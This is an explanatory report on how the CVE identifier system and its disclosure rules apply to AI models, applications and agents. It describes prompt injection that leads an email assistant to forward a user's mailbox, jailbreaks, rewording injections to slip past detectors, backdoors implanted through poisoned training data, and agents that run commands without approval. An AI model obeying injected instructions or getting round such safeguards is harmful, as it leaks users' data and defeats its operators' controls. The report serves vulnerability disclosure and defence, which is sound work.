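# CVE identifiers and vulnerability disclosure for AI systems, and their link to regulatory duties

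## How software vulnerabilities are named and disclosed

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international system that gives each publicly disclosed security vulnerability in a computer product one identifier. The identifier has the form CVE-year-number, as in CVE-1999-0067, and security tools, suppliers' notices and government databases use it to refer to the same defect. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit that does technical work for government, launched the system in 1999, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. CVE was first used mainly for conventional software, but suppliers and researchers now also apply it to AI models, the applications built on them and agents (AI systems that act through other software). Legislators have also begun to require AI companies to report vulnerabilities and incidents.

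### The naming problem

In the 1990s, each security tool maker kept its own list of vulnerabilities and chose its own names for them. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, described the trouble this caused on MITRE's own network. One vulnerability, discovered in 1991, let outsiders who guessed an internal file label get into NFS, a system for sharing files between computers. One vendor's database listed it as "nfs-guess" and another vendor's scanner as "NFS file handle guessing check". A public advisory covered it, along with other vulnerabilities, under the title "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Only a person who read all three descriptions could tell that they matched. Counts of NFS problems also differed. The scanner ran 13 checks, each citing the same six advisories, while one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4. A different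 vulnerability had ten names, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000), and administrators could not apply a fix if they could not tell which problem a notice described.

*The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) argued that a shared list, CVE, would reduce the work of matching vulnerability databases. Each database would map its entries to the list once, so twenty databases would need twenty mappings. Matching every database directly against every other would take 190, and that number grows roughly with the square of the number of databases. The draft list of April 1999 held 663 vulnerabilities, each with a name and a short description.

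Mann and Christey deliberately kept the CVE list bare. Security specialists did not agree on how to classify vulnerabilities, but the pair saw no reason to wait for agreement, because chemists had a list of 33 elements some eighty years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table. They wanted CVE to link databases "and nothing more". Everything else that people now associate with a CVE number, such as its severity score, came from other schemes.

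### One vulnerability, from report to repair

In a hypothetical case, a security researcher named Ines finds a flaw in Tallybook, an accounting program made by Norvane. The program's export page accepts any file name a user types, so anyone with an ordinary login can read any file on the server. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, defines the roles involved in its *Terms and Definitions*. Ines is the finder and, once she tells Norvane, also the reporter. Norvane is the vendor or supplier. The companies that run Tallybook, and will have to install the fix, are the deployers.

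Ines could publish her discovery on a blog the same day. CERT/CC notes that there is no single right way to disclose, and the CVE Program does not impose one. She chooses coordinated disclosure, which means she writes to Norvane privately and agrees to stay silent until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Deadlines vary. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, set its own at 90 days, while processor makers had seven months to prepare for Meltdown, a hardware vulnerability that became public in 2018.

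Norvane is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs within a stated scope, here its own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, the first chance to assign an ID. Norvane's staff confirm the problem, reserve an ID and, as the rules require, tell Ines what it is. The ID in this example is CVE-1900-20417, because the programme sets aside numbers beginning CVE-1900- for examples. While the ID is reserved, the details stay unpublished, but Ines, Norvane and anyone else they bring in can already use the number in their correspondence.

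Nine weeks later Norvane releases version 4.3 and posts an advisory on its website. A vulnerability may not be first disclosed through a CVE Record alone, so the advisory has to appear before the record or with it. Norvane should publish the record within 24 hours of disclosure and must do so within 72. The record needs at least one affected product, the vulnerability's type or cause, a description in English and a link to a public reference. Other organisations can then add to it.

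| Data | In the invented case | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | CVE-1900-20417 | Norvane, as CNA |
| Versions | 4.0 to 4.2 affected, 4.3 repaired | Norvane |
| Weakness type, from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | CWE-22, path traversal | Norvane or NIST |
| Severity, by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | 6.5 out of 10 | Norvane, or NIST where no score exists |
| Machine-readable product name, in Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) form | `cpe:2.3:a:norvane:tallybook:4.2:*:*:*:*:*:*:*` | NIST, if it takes up the record |
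| Known exploitation | None at publication | CISA |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). New CVE records typically reach the NVD within an hour, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. NIST staff read the public references, choose a CWE type, score the severity if nobody has, and write the product names that let a machine recognise the affected software. They no longer aim to do this for every record. They now cover vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, software used within the federal government, and software NIST classes as critical, such as programs that run with elevated privileges. A record outside that scope can have the status "Not Scheduled" (defined in NIST's *Vulnerability Status*). A record for an accounting program for small firms might well get this status, and scanners would then depend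 on whatever product data Norvane put in it.

Finally, the deployer's scanner lists the software on the company's machines, compares names and versions with the published data, finds Tallybook 4.2 and reports CVE-1900-20417. An administrator looks up the number, follows the link to Norvane's advisory and installs 4.3. If criminals start to use the vulnerability against companies that have not updated, CISA can add the ID to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and NIST then aims to complete the NVD entry within one business day.

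### When the supplier cannot or will not assign

Many suppliers are not CNAs. For their products, a finder or supplier can request an ID from a CNA of last resort, which assigns IDs where no other CNA will. MITRE runs one. It prefers requests from the supplier, but accepts a finder's request if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable and the claim appears valid. MITRE does not coordinate the case, so the finder and supplier remain responsible for communicating with each other.

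Suppose instead that Norvane is a CNA and refuses to assign an ID. If the vulnerability is already public, a refusal or 72 hours without a reply moves the question to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, has another CNA or the CNA of last resort assign the ID. If the flaw is still private and Norvane denies that it is a vulnerability, Ines has to open a dispute. MITRE observes that disputes are common with CNAs that set a "bug bar" and assign IDs only above a certain level of risk.

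According to the CVE Program's organisation chart, Roots in turn report to one of two Top-Level Roots, CISA and MITRE. Both report to the CVE Board, which sets the programme's direction. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has become a Root under MITRE. Who holds these roles and who funds them matters a good deal for AI companies, as discussed later.

### What an identifier leaves open

Baker and colleagues warned in 1999 that a CVE number shows neither how severe a vulnerability is nor the order in which people discovered vulnerabilities. This is still true, so CVE-1900-20417 is not necessarily more severe than CVE-1900-20416. CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. NIST adds that MITRE and the CNAs do not help anyone to patch. An ID also does not require anyone to repair the vulnerability. If a deployer must repair Tallybook by Friday, that duty comes from a law, a contract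 or an employer's policy, any of which may use the CVE ID to identify the vulnerability.

Acting on every CVE ID would also waste most of the effort. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company VulnCheck that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of vulnerabilities.

### Vulnerability, weakness, exploit, incident, flaw

People use these five terms loosely, which causes disputes in AI because CVE covers only one of them. For example, an AI assistant might read a user's email and be able to send replies.

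A *weakness* is a general type of error, such as a model's failure to separate the instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Thousands of products may share a weakness, and CWE catalogues these types. A *vulnerability* is an instance of a weakness in a particular product. For example, version 2 of an AI assistant might forward the user's mailbox to a stranger if an incoming email contains instructions to do so. CVE IDs apply only to vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's definition, an attacker must be able to exploit the instance with a "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", which means, roughly, that secrets leak, data change without permission or a service stops working.

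An *exploit* is the means of attack, in this case the email with the hidden instruction. This technique is called prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a model reads so that it acts against its user's or developer's wishes. An *incident* occurs when somebody sends that email to a law firm and its client files leak. Incidents can also occur without a vulnerability, as when an employee pastes the same files into a public chatbot. *Flaw* is the broadest term and covers any defect or unwanted behaviour. If the assistant invents a meeting date, it has a flaw and the user may miss the meeting, but no attacker has gained anything, so the error is not grounds for a CVE ID.

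### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

Most of the 2026 news about AI and CVE is about AI tools that find vulnerabilities in ordinary software, rather than vulnerabilities in AI systems. Cornelißen reported that the number of CVE Records for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, by VulnCheck's count. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the vulnerabilities the company sees to AI-assisted search. The AI developer Anthropic has had much of the publicity for its Glasswing programme, but it accounts for only 442 of the year's records, about half a percent. The rest of the AI-assisted finds come from many researchers and firms that scan code with AI tools. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat researchers see a similar rise, from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August.

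None of these numbers measures how many vulnerabilities AI systems have. When Claude, Anthropic's model, finds a bug in a web browser, the vulnerability is in the browser, not in Claude. Vulnerabilities found by AI and vulnerabilities in AI systems overlap, since an AI tool can find a flaw in the software that serves an AI model. But CVE Records are organized by affected product and don't reliably identify the finder. CNAs may not credit people or tools in the description, and the separate credits field is optional, so anyone counting AI's discoveries has to use other sources to attribute them.

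The surge in CVE records still affects AI suppliers, because the same organisations handle their records. MITRE blames "expanded AI capabilities" for most of the year's difficulties and plans to automate more of its request sorting. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public in August how to modernise the NVD for AI-driven research. In September, CISA followed with a plan to reform CVE's governance and data. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that experts see volume as the main reason for the plan. A forecast at that time of 96,000 records by the end of the year was out of date about two months later.

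### Where AI strains the machinery

CVE rules forbid a CNA to grant or refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI, cloud or any other kind of technology. A missing password check in a chatbot's web server fits the system as well as the Tallybook example does. Vulnerabilities in what a model has learned are harder to fit.

Norvane's programmers can find the line where a check is missing and add it. When an AI assistant obeys a stranger's email, there is no such line to fix, because the behaviour arises from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. More training or an added filter usually makes the behaviour rarer without removing it. This makes it hard to decide how many CVE IDs to assign. Two problems get two IDs if a supplier can fix each independently of the other, and a single ID if the CNA is unsure. If two differently worded attacks work on the same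 model, the supplier may not know whether they are independent until it has retrained the model and tried both again. Some attacks usually still work after retraining, and CVE's rules let the CNA treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as either a new vulnerability or part of the old one. The next section takes up the harder question of whether a way around an imperfect safeguard counts as a vulnerability at all.

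Randomness also makes it harder to check a reported vulnerability or its fix. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one try and succeed on the next. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that succeeds 2 percent of the time, a supplier who stops after 50 tries has a 36 percent chance of seeing only failures and wrongly concluding that the report is false or that the fix works. It takes about 150 tries to reduce that chance to 5 percent. A 2 percent success rate can still be enough for a criminal who has ten thousand addresses to target.

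Many AI products also run only on the provider's servers. A Tallybook user knows the software is version 4.2 until somebody upgrades it, but the provider of a hosted assistant can change the model overnight without telling anyone. Ines's proof may stop working before anyone has confirmed it, and a later update may bring the behaviour back. CVE's rules partly address this. A record can give dates where there are no versions, and the CNA must tag records that concern only hosted services. But customers still have no affected software to scan for on their machines and no patch to install. The case for publishing at all is also weaker, because CVE's rules recommend disclosure mainly when a vulnerability could cause significant harm or when someone other than the supplier needs to act.

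Text that attacks one model successfully sometimes works against others, including other companies' models that share no code with the first, which raises the question of how many CVE IDs to assign. Mann and Christey asked in 1999 how finely a list should divide vulnerabilities, and compared the choice to that between "bear", "grizzly bear" and "Kodiak bear". Under today's rules, software products that share the vulnerable code share one ID, and products that do not, or might not, should get separate ones. The rules do not mention weights. If weights count as code, a thousand models adapted from one openly published model could share a single ID. Otherwise, each might need its own. A different rule covers applications that call somebody else's model. Each application that uses the model insecurely gets its own ID if a secure way of using the model exists, and otherwise one ID covers them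 all. Developers disagree about whether a secure way exists in the case of prompt injection.

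## When a flaw in an AI system qualifies for a CVE ID

The CVE Program has no separate test for AI, so CNAs apply the same rules to a report about a chatbot or an agent as to one about any other software. Version 4.2.0 of the program's CNA Operational Rules, in effect since 25 August 2026, mentions AI only once, in the rule that CNAs must not decide whether to assign an ID based on the type of technology alone. The other rules cover products, attackers and safeguards in general terms, and people who apply them to trained models reach different results.

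### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE definition of a vulnerability refers first to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and then to conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The rules do not specify whether a flaw must satisfy both parts or only one. This rarely matters for ordinary software, since stealing a file both breaches confidentiality and breaks a policy. The question matters a good deal for AI, because suppliers train models to follow many policies that have nothing to do with these three properties.

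An email assistant that forwards a user's mailbox on instructions in a stranger's message breaks an implicit policy, because every user assumes the assistant keeps mail private, even if its supplier never wrote that down. If the same assistant explains how to pick a lock after its supplier trained it to refuse, it breaks the supplier's policy, but it is debatable whether a rule about lock-picking is a *security* policy. The CNA has to decide, since the rules leave policy violations to its judgement.

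A CNA should also reject any behaviour that has no security impact. A behaviour has a security impact if, for example, it gives an attacker more access or makes the target less available. Wrong answers, such as the invented meeting date, usually have no such impact.

The most important rule for AI safeguards is that a CNA should not treat a way past an "inherently imperfect" detection or exploit-mitigation technique as a vulnerability. The CVE Program reworded this rule in version 4.2.0, which gives two examples of exceptions: the technique is "fundamentally ineffective", or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. Suppose a supplier filters incoming mail for hidden instructions before its assistant reads it. If the filter misjudges a cleverly worded message, that is a bypass and should not be treated as a vulnerability. But if a programming error makes the filter skip every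 message above a certain length, that is an ordinary, fixable bug, and a CNA can assign an ID to it.

"Fundamentally ineffective" is harder to apply because the rules set no threshold. A safeguard that stops 99 percent of attempts is imperfect but not ineffective, while one that any patient attacker can defeat within an hour might be ineffective. Oddly, a weaker safeguard also makes a flaw more likely to qualify for a CVE ID under these rules.

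In the rules, "must" means mandatory, "should" means recommended and "may" means discretionary. Nearly every rule that decides an AI case uses "should" or "may", so two CNAs can reach opposite conclusions about similar prompt injections without breaking the rules. When a CNA has made a good-faith effort and still cannot decide, it should err on the side of assigning an ID, so that people can at least use the ID to discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus develops around such an issue, the programme must consider updating its rules.

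The rules became technology-neutral in 2024, after a long effort to decide how CVE should treat cloud services. Notes from the CVE Program's (2024) October workshop for CNAs describe the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" but also state that CNAs keep their discretion over what receives a CVE ID. A CNA may therefore decline to assign an ID for a jailbreak (an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse) because it gets around an imperfect safeguard, but not merely because the product is a language model.

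Some AI flaws do not qualify for a CVE ID, however serious they are. A CNA should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available, which excludes models that a company uses only internally. It also must not assign them for vulnerabilities deliberately built in for teaching or research. That rule seems to cover a model that researchers backdoor for study and publish as backdoored.

### One vulnerability, one ID

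Suppliers sometimes describe several distinct vulnerabilities under a single CVE ID. This is convenient for a supplier that fixes them all in one release, but it makes it harder for others to score each vulnerability, scan for it or track attacks on it. Version 4.2.0 of the rules says only that CNAs "should" give separate vulnerabilities separate IDs. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September, the Board planned to change "should" to "must" after a one-week vote. It also planned an escalation path for CNAs that do not comply, with removal from the programme as the last step.

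The stricter wording would have a clear effect on application-level flaws, which are flaws in the software that loads, serves or surrounds a model. If an agent sends files without asking and also displays links that leak data, its programmers can fix each problem independently, so the supplier would have to publish two IDs.

Model-level flaws, however, lie in a model's weights or learned behaviour, and the supplier often cannot tell whether it could have repaired them separately. When in doubt, CNAs use a single ID. If the Board makes that rule mandatory as well, twenty prompt injections that stop working after one round of retraining would have to share an ID. The September change may therefore do little to give model-level flaws separate IDs.

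### The supplier's first say

The supplier normally decides first whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree, but anyone may dispute a denial.

Version 4.2.0 widened this difference for reports that are still private. If the supplier accepts that the flaw is a vulnerability but declines to assign an ID, a reporter that is itself a CNA with suitable scope can assign one without a dispute, or ask a CNA of last resort to do so. If the supplier denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the reporter must still go through a dispute. A supplier that wants to keep a model-level flaw off the CVE List is therefore better off denying that it is a vulnerability than admitting it and refusing to assign an ID.

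Another new rule reduces the supplier's control: a CNA must offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict what people need to do to assign and publish it. Many companies take reports through bug bounties, which pay finders and often bind them to secrecy. A CNA that accepts requests only under such terms effectively gives up its right to decide first whether to assign an ID.

A supplier's denial that a flaw is a vulnerability is not always final. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January describe an anonymised case in which a supplier did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. A second CNA agreed with the researcher, brought the dispute to MITRE and eventually published the record itself. Board members explained that the widely quoted 72 hours for assigning an ID begin when somebody determines that a vulnerability exists, not when the report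 arrives. Reports about models tend to stall before that determination. If a supplier does not respond, the question goes to a Root only when the flaw is already public.

According to a comment in the 2024 workshop notes, suppliers have no mechanism to block the assignment of a CVE ID. The most a supplier can do is decline to assign one, then dispute the record after somebody else writes it. The record may then carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation.

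### The CVE Program's view of AI

The CVE Program initially took a narrow view of which AI flaws qualified. In July 2023, its Board wanted to tell CNAs which AI flaws fell within CVE's scope, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2023). The example in the notes is that a model training issue is not a vulnerability. The Board also decided to invite NVIDIA, which had raised a concern about the subject with a Board member.

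The view had broadened by the following spring, when participants in a workshop after VulnCon, a conference on vulnerability management, applied a draft of the new CNA rules to examples of supposed AI vulnerabilities. They concluded that nothing prevented CNAs from assigning IDs to vulnerabilities in large language models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 17 April. This conclusion did not settle which flaws in a language model are vulnerabilities.

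The programme published a blog post on AI that summer, intended as the first in a series on what is in and out of scope, and an AI Working Group took up the harder questions. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August, the group regarded vulnerabilities in AI tools as straightforward. It was less sure about poor output, models used outside the field they were trained for (such as a medical model in a business setting), and services that change daily, so that a version number means little.

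By the October workshop, the group had concluded that poor output does not qualify for a CVE ID. Members had also discussed models that write insecure code. The same model can produce both secure and insecure code, so showing that it is at fault may require statistics rather than one bad example. Another open question was whether a user's unintended access to a model's reasoning, the working text it generates before an answer, should qualify.

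The workshop notes also contain the programme's clearest public statement in favour of IDs for models, which is that a language model could warrant one if it violates an explicit or implicit security policy. According to the notes, providers are generally not specific about what their models will not generate. The policy test gives them a reason to stay vague, because a researcher cannot easily prove that a model violated a policy its provider never stated.

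In 2025 the working group collected a sample of existing AI-related records and started a playbook for sorting reports and assigning IDs, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) from the middle of the year. It presented a draft to the Board on 1 October. That day's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe the draft as guidance for organisations that release AI-enabled products. It covered prompt injection and deserialization bugs (vulnerabilities in the code that turns a stored model file back into a program object). The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models. Board members wanted a more precise distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post. A finished playbook does not appear to be public, and the August 2026 rules do not mention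 one.

The draft emphasizes applications, where problems usually lie. This does not mean that models cannot have vulnerabilities, and the minutes record no such finding.

*No CVE, No Problem*, from the security company Zafran, reports that the group suggested dividing prompt injections by their effect. Injections that amount to a bypass of detection would generally get no ID, while those that produce a familiar security weakness, such as hidden functionality or the exposure of personal data, could get one. This division fits the present rules well, but it was an early conclusion and CNAs do not have to follow it.

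### NVIDIA's case against IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument for keeping models out of CVE. NVIDIA describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads, queries and connects to users. It argues that most CVE IDs proposed for models concern a bug in that other software, a supply-chain problem such as tampered weights, or a statistical property of the model, such as its tendency to memorise data.

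NVIDIA proposes that a CNA ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is so specific to that model that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

The CVE rules do not require a fix, and they cover even products that suppliers no longer repair. The argument's premise that CVE tracks discrete, fixable weaknesses is therefore stricter than the rules, though it fairly describes most CVE Records. Whether flaws can be fixed independently affects only how many IDs a CNA assigns.

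The part of the premise about discrete flaws is the stronger one. A supplier can usually state which versions of a program lack a check, but nobody can list all the inputs that manipulate a model, and the next version will probably share much of the problem. Still, a published weight file is as definite an object as a program file. A company that learns that one version of a model leaks data can return to an earlier version or cut off the model's access to company documents, as administrators do when ordinary software has no patch.

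NVIDIA next argues that attacks on models exploit normal inference, the process by which a model turns inputs into outputs. It compares them to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a surname. The database runs the commands as designed, so the vulnerability is in the application that passed them on.

This comparison is imperfect. Databases let application developers reliably mark a surname as data, so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and training makes it usually, but not always, favour the developer's instructions.

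Under the rule on shared functions, each application gets its own ID only if there is a secure way to use the model, so NVIDIA's argument depends on there being one. Many products can use the model securely. A developer can deny private files to any assistant that reads strangers' mail, or require approval before it sends anything out. The assistant may still obey a stranger's instructions, but it will either have no private files to leak or be unable to send them out on its own. NVIDIA is right to place the vulnerability in the application when the developer could have made such a choice. Its argument is weaker when the product's whole purpose is to read untrusted text and act on private data, because these restrictions would defeat that purpose.

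Calling a model's inference "normal" also doesn't rule out an ID, because a system can work as designed and still be vulnerable. MD5, an old algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files, still computes exactly what its designer intended, but it became insecure once attackers could produce two files with the same fingerprint. It has an ID, CVE-2004-2761, which the CNA rules cite as an example of a vulnerability that arose as computing power grew. NVIDIA could reply that MD5's users had better algorithms to move to, while every language model is open to manipulation to some degree. That is a good reply, but it depends on the lack of an alternative, not on whether the model's inference was normal.

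NVIDIA's remaining premise is that these attacks work on all models, so an ID for one model gives users nothing to act on. This confuses a weakness with a vulnerability. Any program written in C can contain memory errors, and that general weakness belongs in CWE, but CNAs still assign CVE IDs to the particular memory errors found in particular programs. Likewise, all large models may memorise some of their training data, but only certain models will recite a particular patient's record.

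NVIDIA's point does hold for reports that name only a class of weakness. "This model is susceptible to adversarial inputs" is true of every model, so it would not help anyone choose between them. A single ID for all prompt injection would be little better, because scanners would have to flag every product that contains a language model.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for model weights that have been deliberately backdoored. An attacker can implant a backdoor by adding malicious samples to the training data, which gives the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger. NVIDIA accepts that such weights are a "discrete, trackable artifact" and may warrant a CVE ID, though it thinks checking where data and models come from is often a better remedy.

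The exception for backdoored models is sensible, but it undermines the premise about normal inference, since a backdoored model also applies its parameters as trained. It qualifies because the harmful behaviour is reproducible and belongs to identifiable files. If that is the test, intent should not matter much, and an accidental flaw that is equally reproducible and specific to certain weights should also qualify. Memorised private data can meet that test, though NVIDIA excludes it.

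A CNA also could not turn NVIDIA's conclusion into a general policy of rejecting every report about weights, because that would come close to deciding by type of technology, which the CVE rules forbid. To reject a report, the CNA would have to show in each case, for example, that the flaw has no security impact or that it only gets around an imperfect safeguard.

Others object to CVE IDs for models on practical grounds. CISA once recommended that AI engineers track model vulnerabilities with something like the CVE system. StackAware's podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* calls this bad advice because CVE already produces a lot of noise and AI systems are non-deterministic. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* instead favours building AI vulnerability standards into trusted systems such as CVE.

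StackAware's complaint about noise has become more persuasive now that the annual count is near 100,000. Randomness is a weaker reason to refuse a CVE ID. CNAs already assign IDs to some conventional vulnerabilities for which most attack attempts fail, because the attack works only when two operations happen to overlap at the right instant. A CNA needs "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, and a measured success rate over many attempts can supply it. In the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 29 October, Board members worried about low-quality reports suggested clearer baseline requirements for edge cases and, where practical, stronger evidence, such as proof that an attacker can exploit the flaw. They passed the topic to the AI Working Group.

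### Seven hard cases

The table gives the likely result of applying version 4.2.0 of the rules to seven kinds of flaw. These results are interpretations, not decisions by the CVE Program, and a CNA could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Flaw | CVE ID? | Affected product | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a model file runs an attacker's code | Yes | The framework that loads the file | Did the user have reason to expect that loading was safe? |
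| Prompt injection leaks a user's data | Usually | The application, in most cases | Did data leave, or did an instruction merely pass a filter? |
| A jailbreak produces forbidden text | Usually not | None | Does the attacker gain anything beyond the text? |
| A model recites private training data | Disputed | The model, or the service that exposes it | Was the information confidential? |
| An altered image fools a classifier | Depends on use | The product that relies on the classifier | Does the mistake give an attacker access? |
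| Published weights contain a backdoor | Permitted | The particular weight files | Did somebody modify a legitimate model? |
| An agent acts without approval by default | Often | The agent | How well known is the default, and does it allow direct exploitation? |

**Code in a model file.** Some model file formats, including Python's pickle format, can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. An attacker who persuades someone to load such a file can take over the machine. NVIDIA attributes the vulnerability to the framework, and the working group's draft playbook also covers this type of bug. The malicious file gets no ID of its own, because a CNA must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. The decision is harder when the supplier warns users in the framework's documentation to load only files they trust. A CNA may decide that a well-documented and widely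 known default is not a vulnerability, so the framework may not get an ID even though loading an untrusted file is still dangerous.

Suppose a researcher rewords a hidden prompt injection until an assistant's detector misses it. A report that shows only this bypass will probably not get an ID. If the assistant then sends part of the mailbox to an outside address, the report shows a loss of confidentiality that results from the assistant's ability to read mail and send it without restriction. The wording of the attack may be identical in both reports, so a finder who wants an ID should demonstrate the consequence, using a test account.

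A user who jailbreaks a model into writing something its supplier forbids has defeated an imperfect safeguard, but normally gains no new access to anyone's data or systems. Either fact is enough for a CNA to decline to assign a CVE ID. The text may still be dangerous, for example if it helps somebody build a weapon, but CVE has no category for harm that a product's output makes possible elsewhere. Other reporting schemes, discussed later, cover some of these harms. If the same input makes an agent run a command or open another customer's file, the attacker has gained access, and the flaw can qualify even though the method was a jailbreak.

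An attacker who extracts a private medical record that a model memorised from its training data has breached confidentiality in the ordinary sense, but extracting a memorised public web page reveals nothing secret. In membership inference, a milder attack, the attacker predicts whether a given record was in the training data. This is harmless for a model trained on newspapers, but it could reveal a diagnosis if all the records came from one HIV clinic.

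NVIDIA regards both attacks as the result of expected model behaviour, which it says developers should control at the system level by monitoring queries or applying differential privacy. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can influence a result. In machine learning, developers most often apply it by adding noise during training, which changes the model's weights. At least one of NVIDIA's remedies can therefore repair the model itself, which makes it harder to argue that the model was never the faulty component.

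Adversarial images contain small changes, invisible to a person, that can make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Whether such an error qualifies for a CVE ID depends on the product. It has no security impact in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but in a door lock that recognises faces it could let an intruder in, and a CNA would have good grounds to assign an ID to the lock's flaw. A program that scans images for illegal material presents a different problem, because an altered picture that gets through has evaded an imperfect detector. The traffic sign is the least certain case. The danger is physical and the attacker gains no access, but a CNA could hold that the attack harms the integrity of the data the car acts on.

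**Backdoored weights.** A CNA may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to make it malicious. This covers a popular open model whose weights an intruder has replaced, but not a model that criminals trained from the start for their own use, which is closer to malicious code and so gets no ID. A record for the altered model would be useful in the way NVIDIA wants, because it could name the affected files and users could delete them. The main obstacle is evidence. A finder who knows the trigger can demonstrate the behaviour on demand, but one who only suspects a backdoor may have nothing to show a CNA.

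**Unsafe defaults in agents.** The CVE Program expanded its guidance on insecure defaults in version 4.2.0. Suppose a coding agent runs commands on its user's computer without asking for approval. A CNA should treat this setting as a vulnerability if it is the default and the documentation hardly mentions it, but not if the user turned off the approval step after a clear warning.

An agent that ships with approvals off, and is prominently documented as doing so, falls between these cases. CNAs should count defaults that enable direct exploitation as vulnerabilities, but they may exclude defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known, and this agent could fall under both rules. According to the guidance, decisions about defaults are more likely than others to end in dispute. If the supplier later turns approvals on by default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree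 that a vulnerability existed.

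## What published AI-related CVE records cover

CNAs have a good deal of discretion over AI flaws, and their published records are the best evidence of how they use it. Most of these records describe ordinary software bugs in AI products. Fewer involve attacks on a model's behaviour, and for these CNAs usually list the application around the model as the affected product.

### The AISec 2025 study

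Maugeri (2025) analysed about 128,000 CVE Records from 2021 to 2025 in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, a paper for AISec, a workshop on AI and security. To sort the records, Maugeri built a system of AI agents on an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another checks it. The system put each record into one of three categories: Non-AI, AI Supply Chain (traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on) and Adversarial AI (attacks aimed at the model itself).

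About 1.57 percent of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of these, about 1,340, were supply-chain vulnerabilities. The other 670 or so were adversarial vulnerabilities, and disclosures of these increased from 2024.

These shares are sensitive to small classifier errors because AI records are so rare. Mislabelling one in every hundred ordinary records as AI-related would add about 1,260 false entries, well over half the total the classifier found, so the percentages are better read as rough estimates. The finding that conventional bugs outnumber attacks on models is more reliable, since later studies using other methods found the same.

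The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy includes evasion (inputs that make a model produce wrong outputs), poisoning (corrupted training data), privacy attacks and prompt injection. Some categories had few records, and Maugeri concludes that they need more research and more detailed reporting.

The gaps may also exist because CNAs should refuse IDs for some of these attacks, such as an altered image that does no more than get past an imperfect detector. More research on such attacks would therefore not necessarily lead to more CVE Records.

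Maugeri also recommends that future studies supplement CVE Records with the full text of suppliers' advisories and the related catalogue entries on weaknesses and attack patterns. This seems right, because many records are too short to show how the model was involved.

### Why the totals differ

Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, 34.6 percent more than the year before. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* puts that count at 4.42 percent of all CVEs published that year, nearly three times the share in Maugeri's study. Growth cannot explain the whole difference, because Trend Micro's figures imply about 1,580 records for 2024, which makes its total for two years far higher than Maugeri's for the whole period from 2021. The two counts must define "AI-related" differently.

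Fluency Security, another security company, found only four AI-related CVEs in 2024, all prompt injections. It searched the NVD for vulnerabilities in AI frameworks and their implementations, and left out secondary products such as WordPress plugins with AI features. Trend Micro's figure for the same year is almost 400 times as large. Four looks too low even by Fluency's definition, since the 2024 records include CVE-2024-37032, a file-path vulnerability in Ollama, a popular program for running models.

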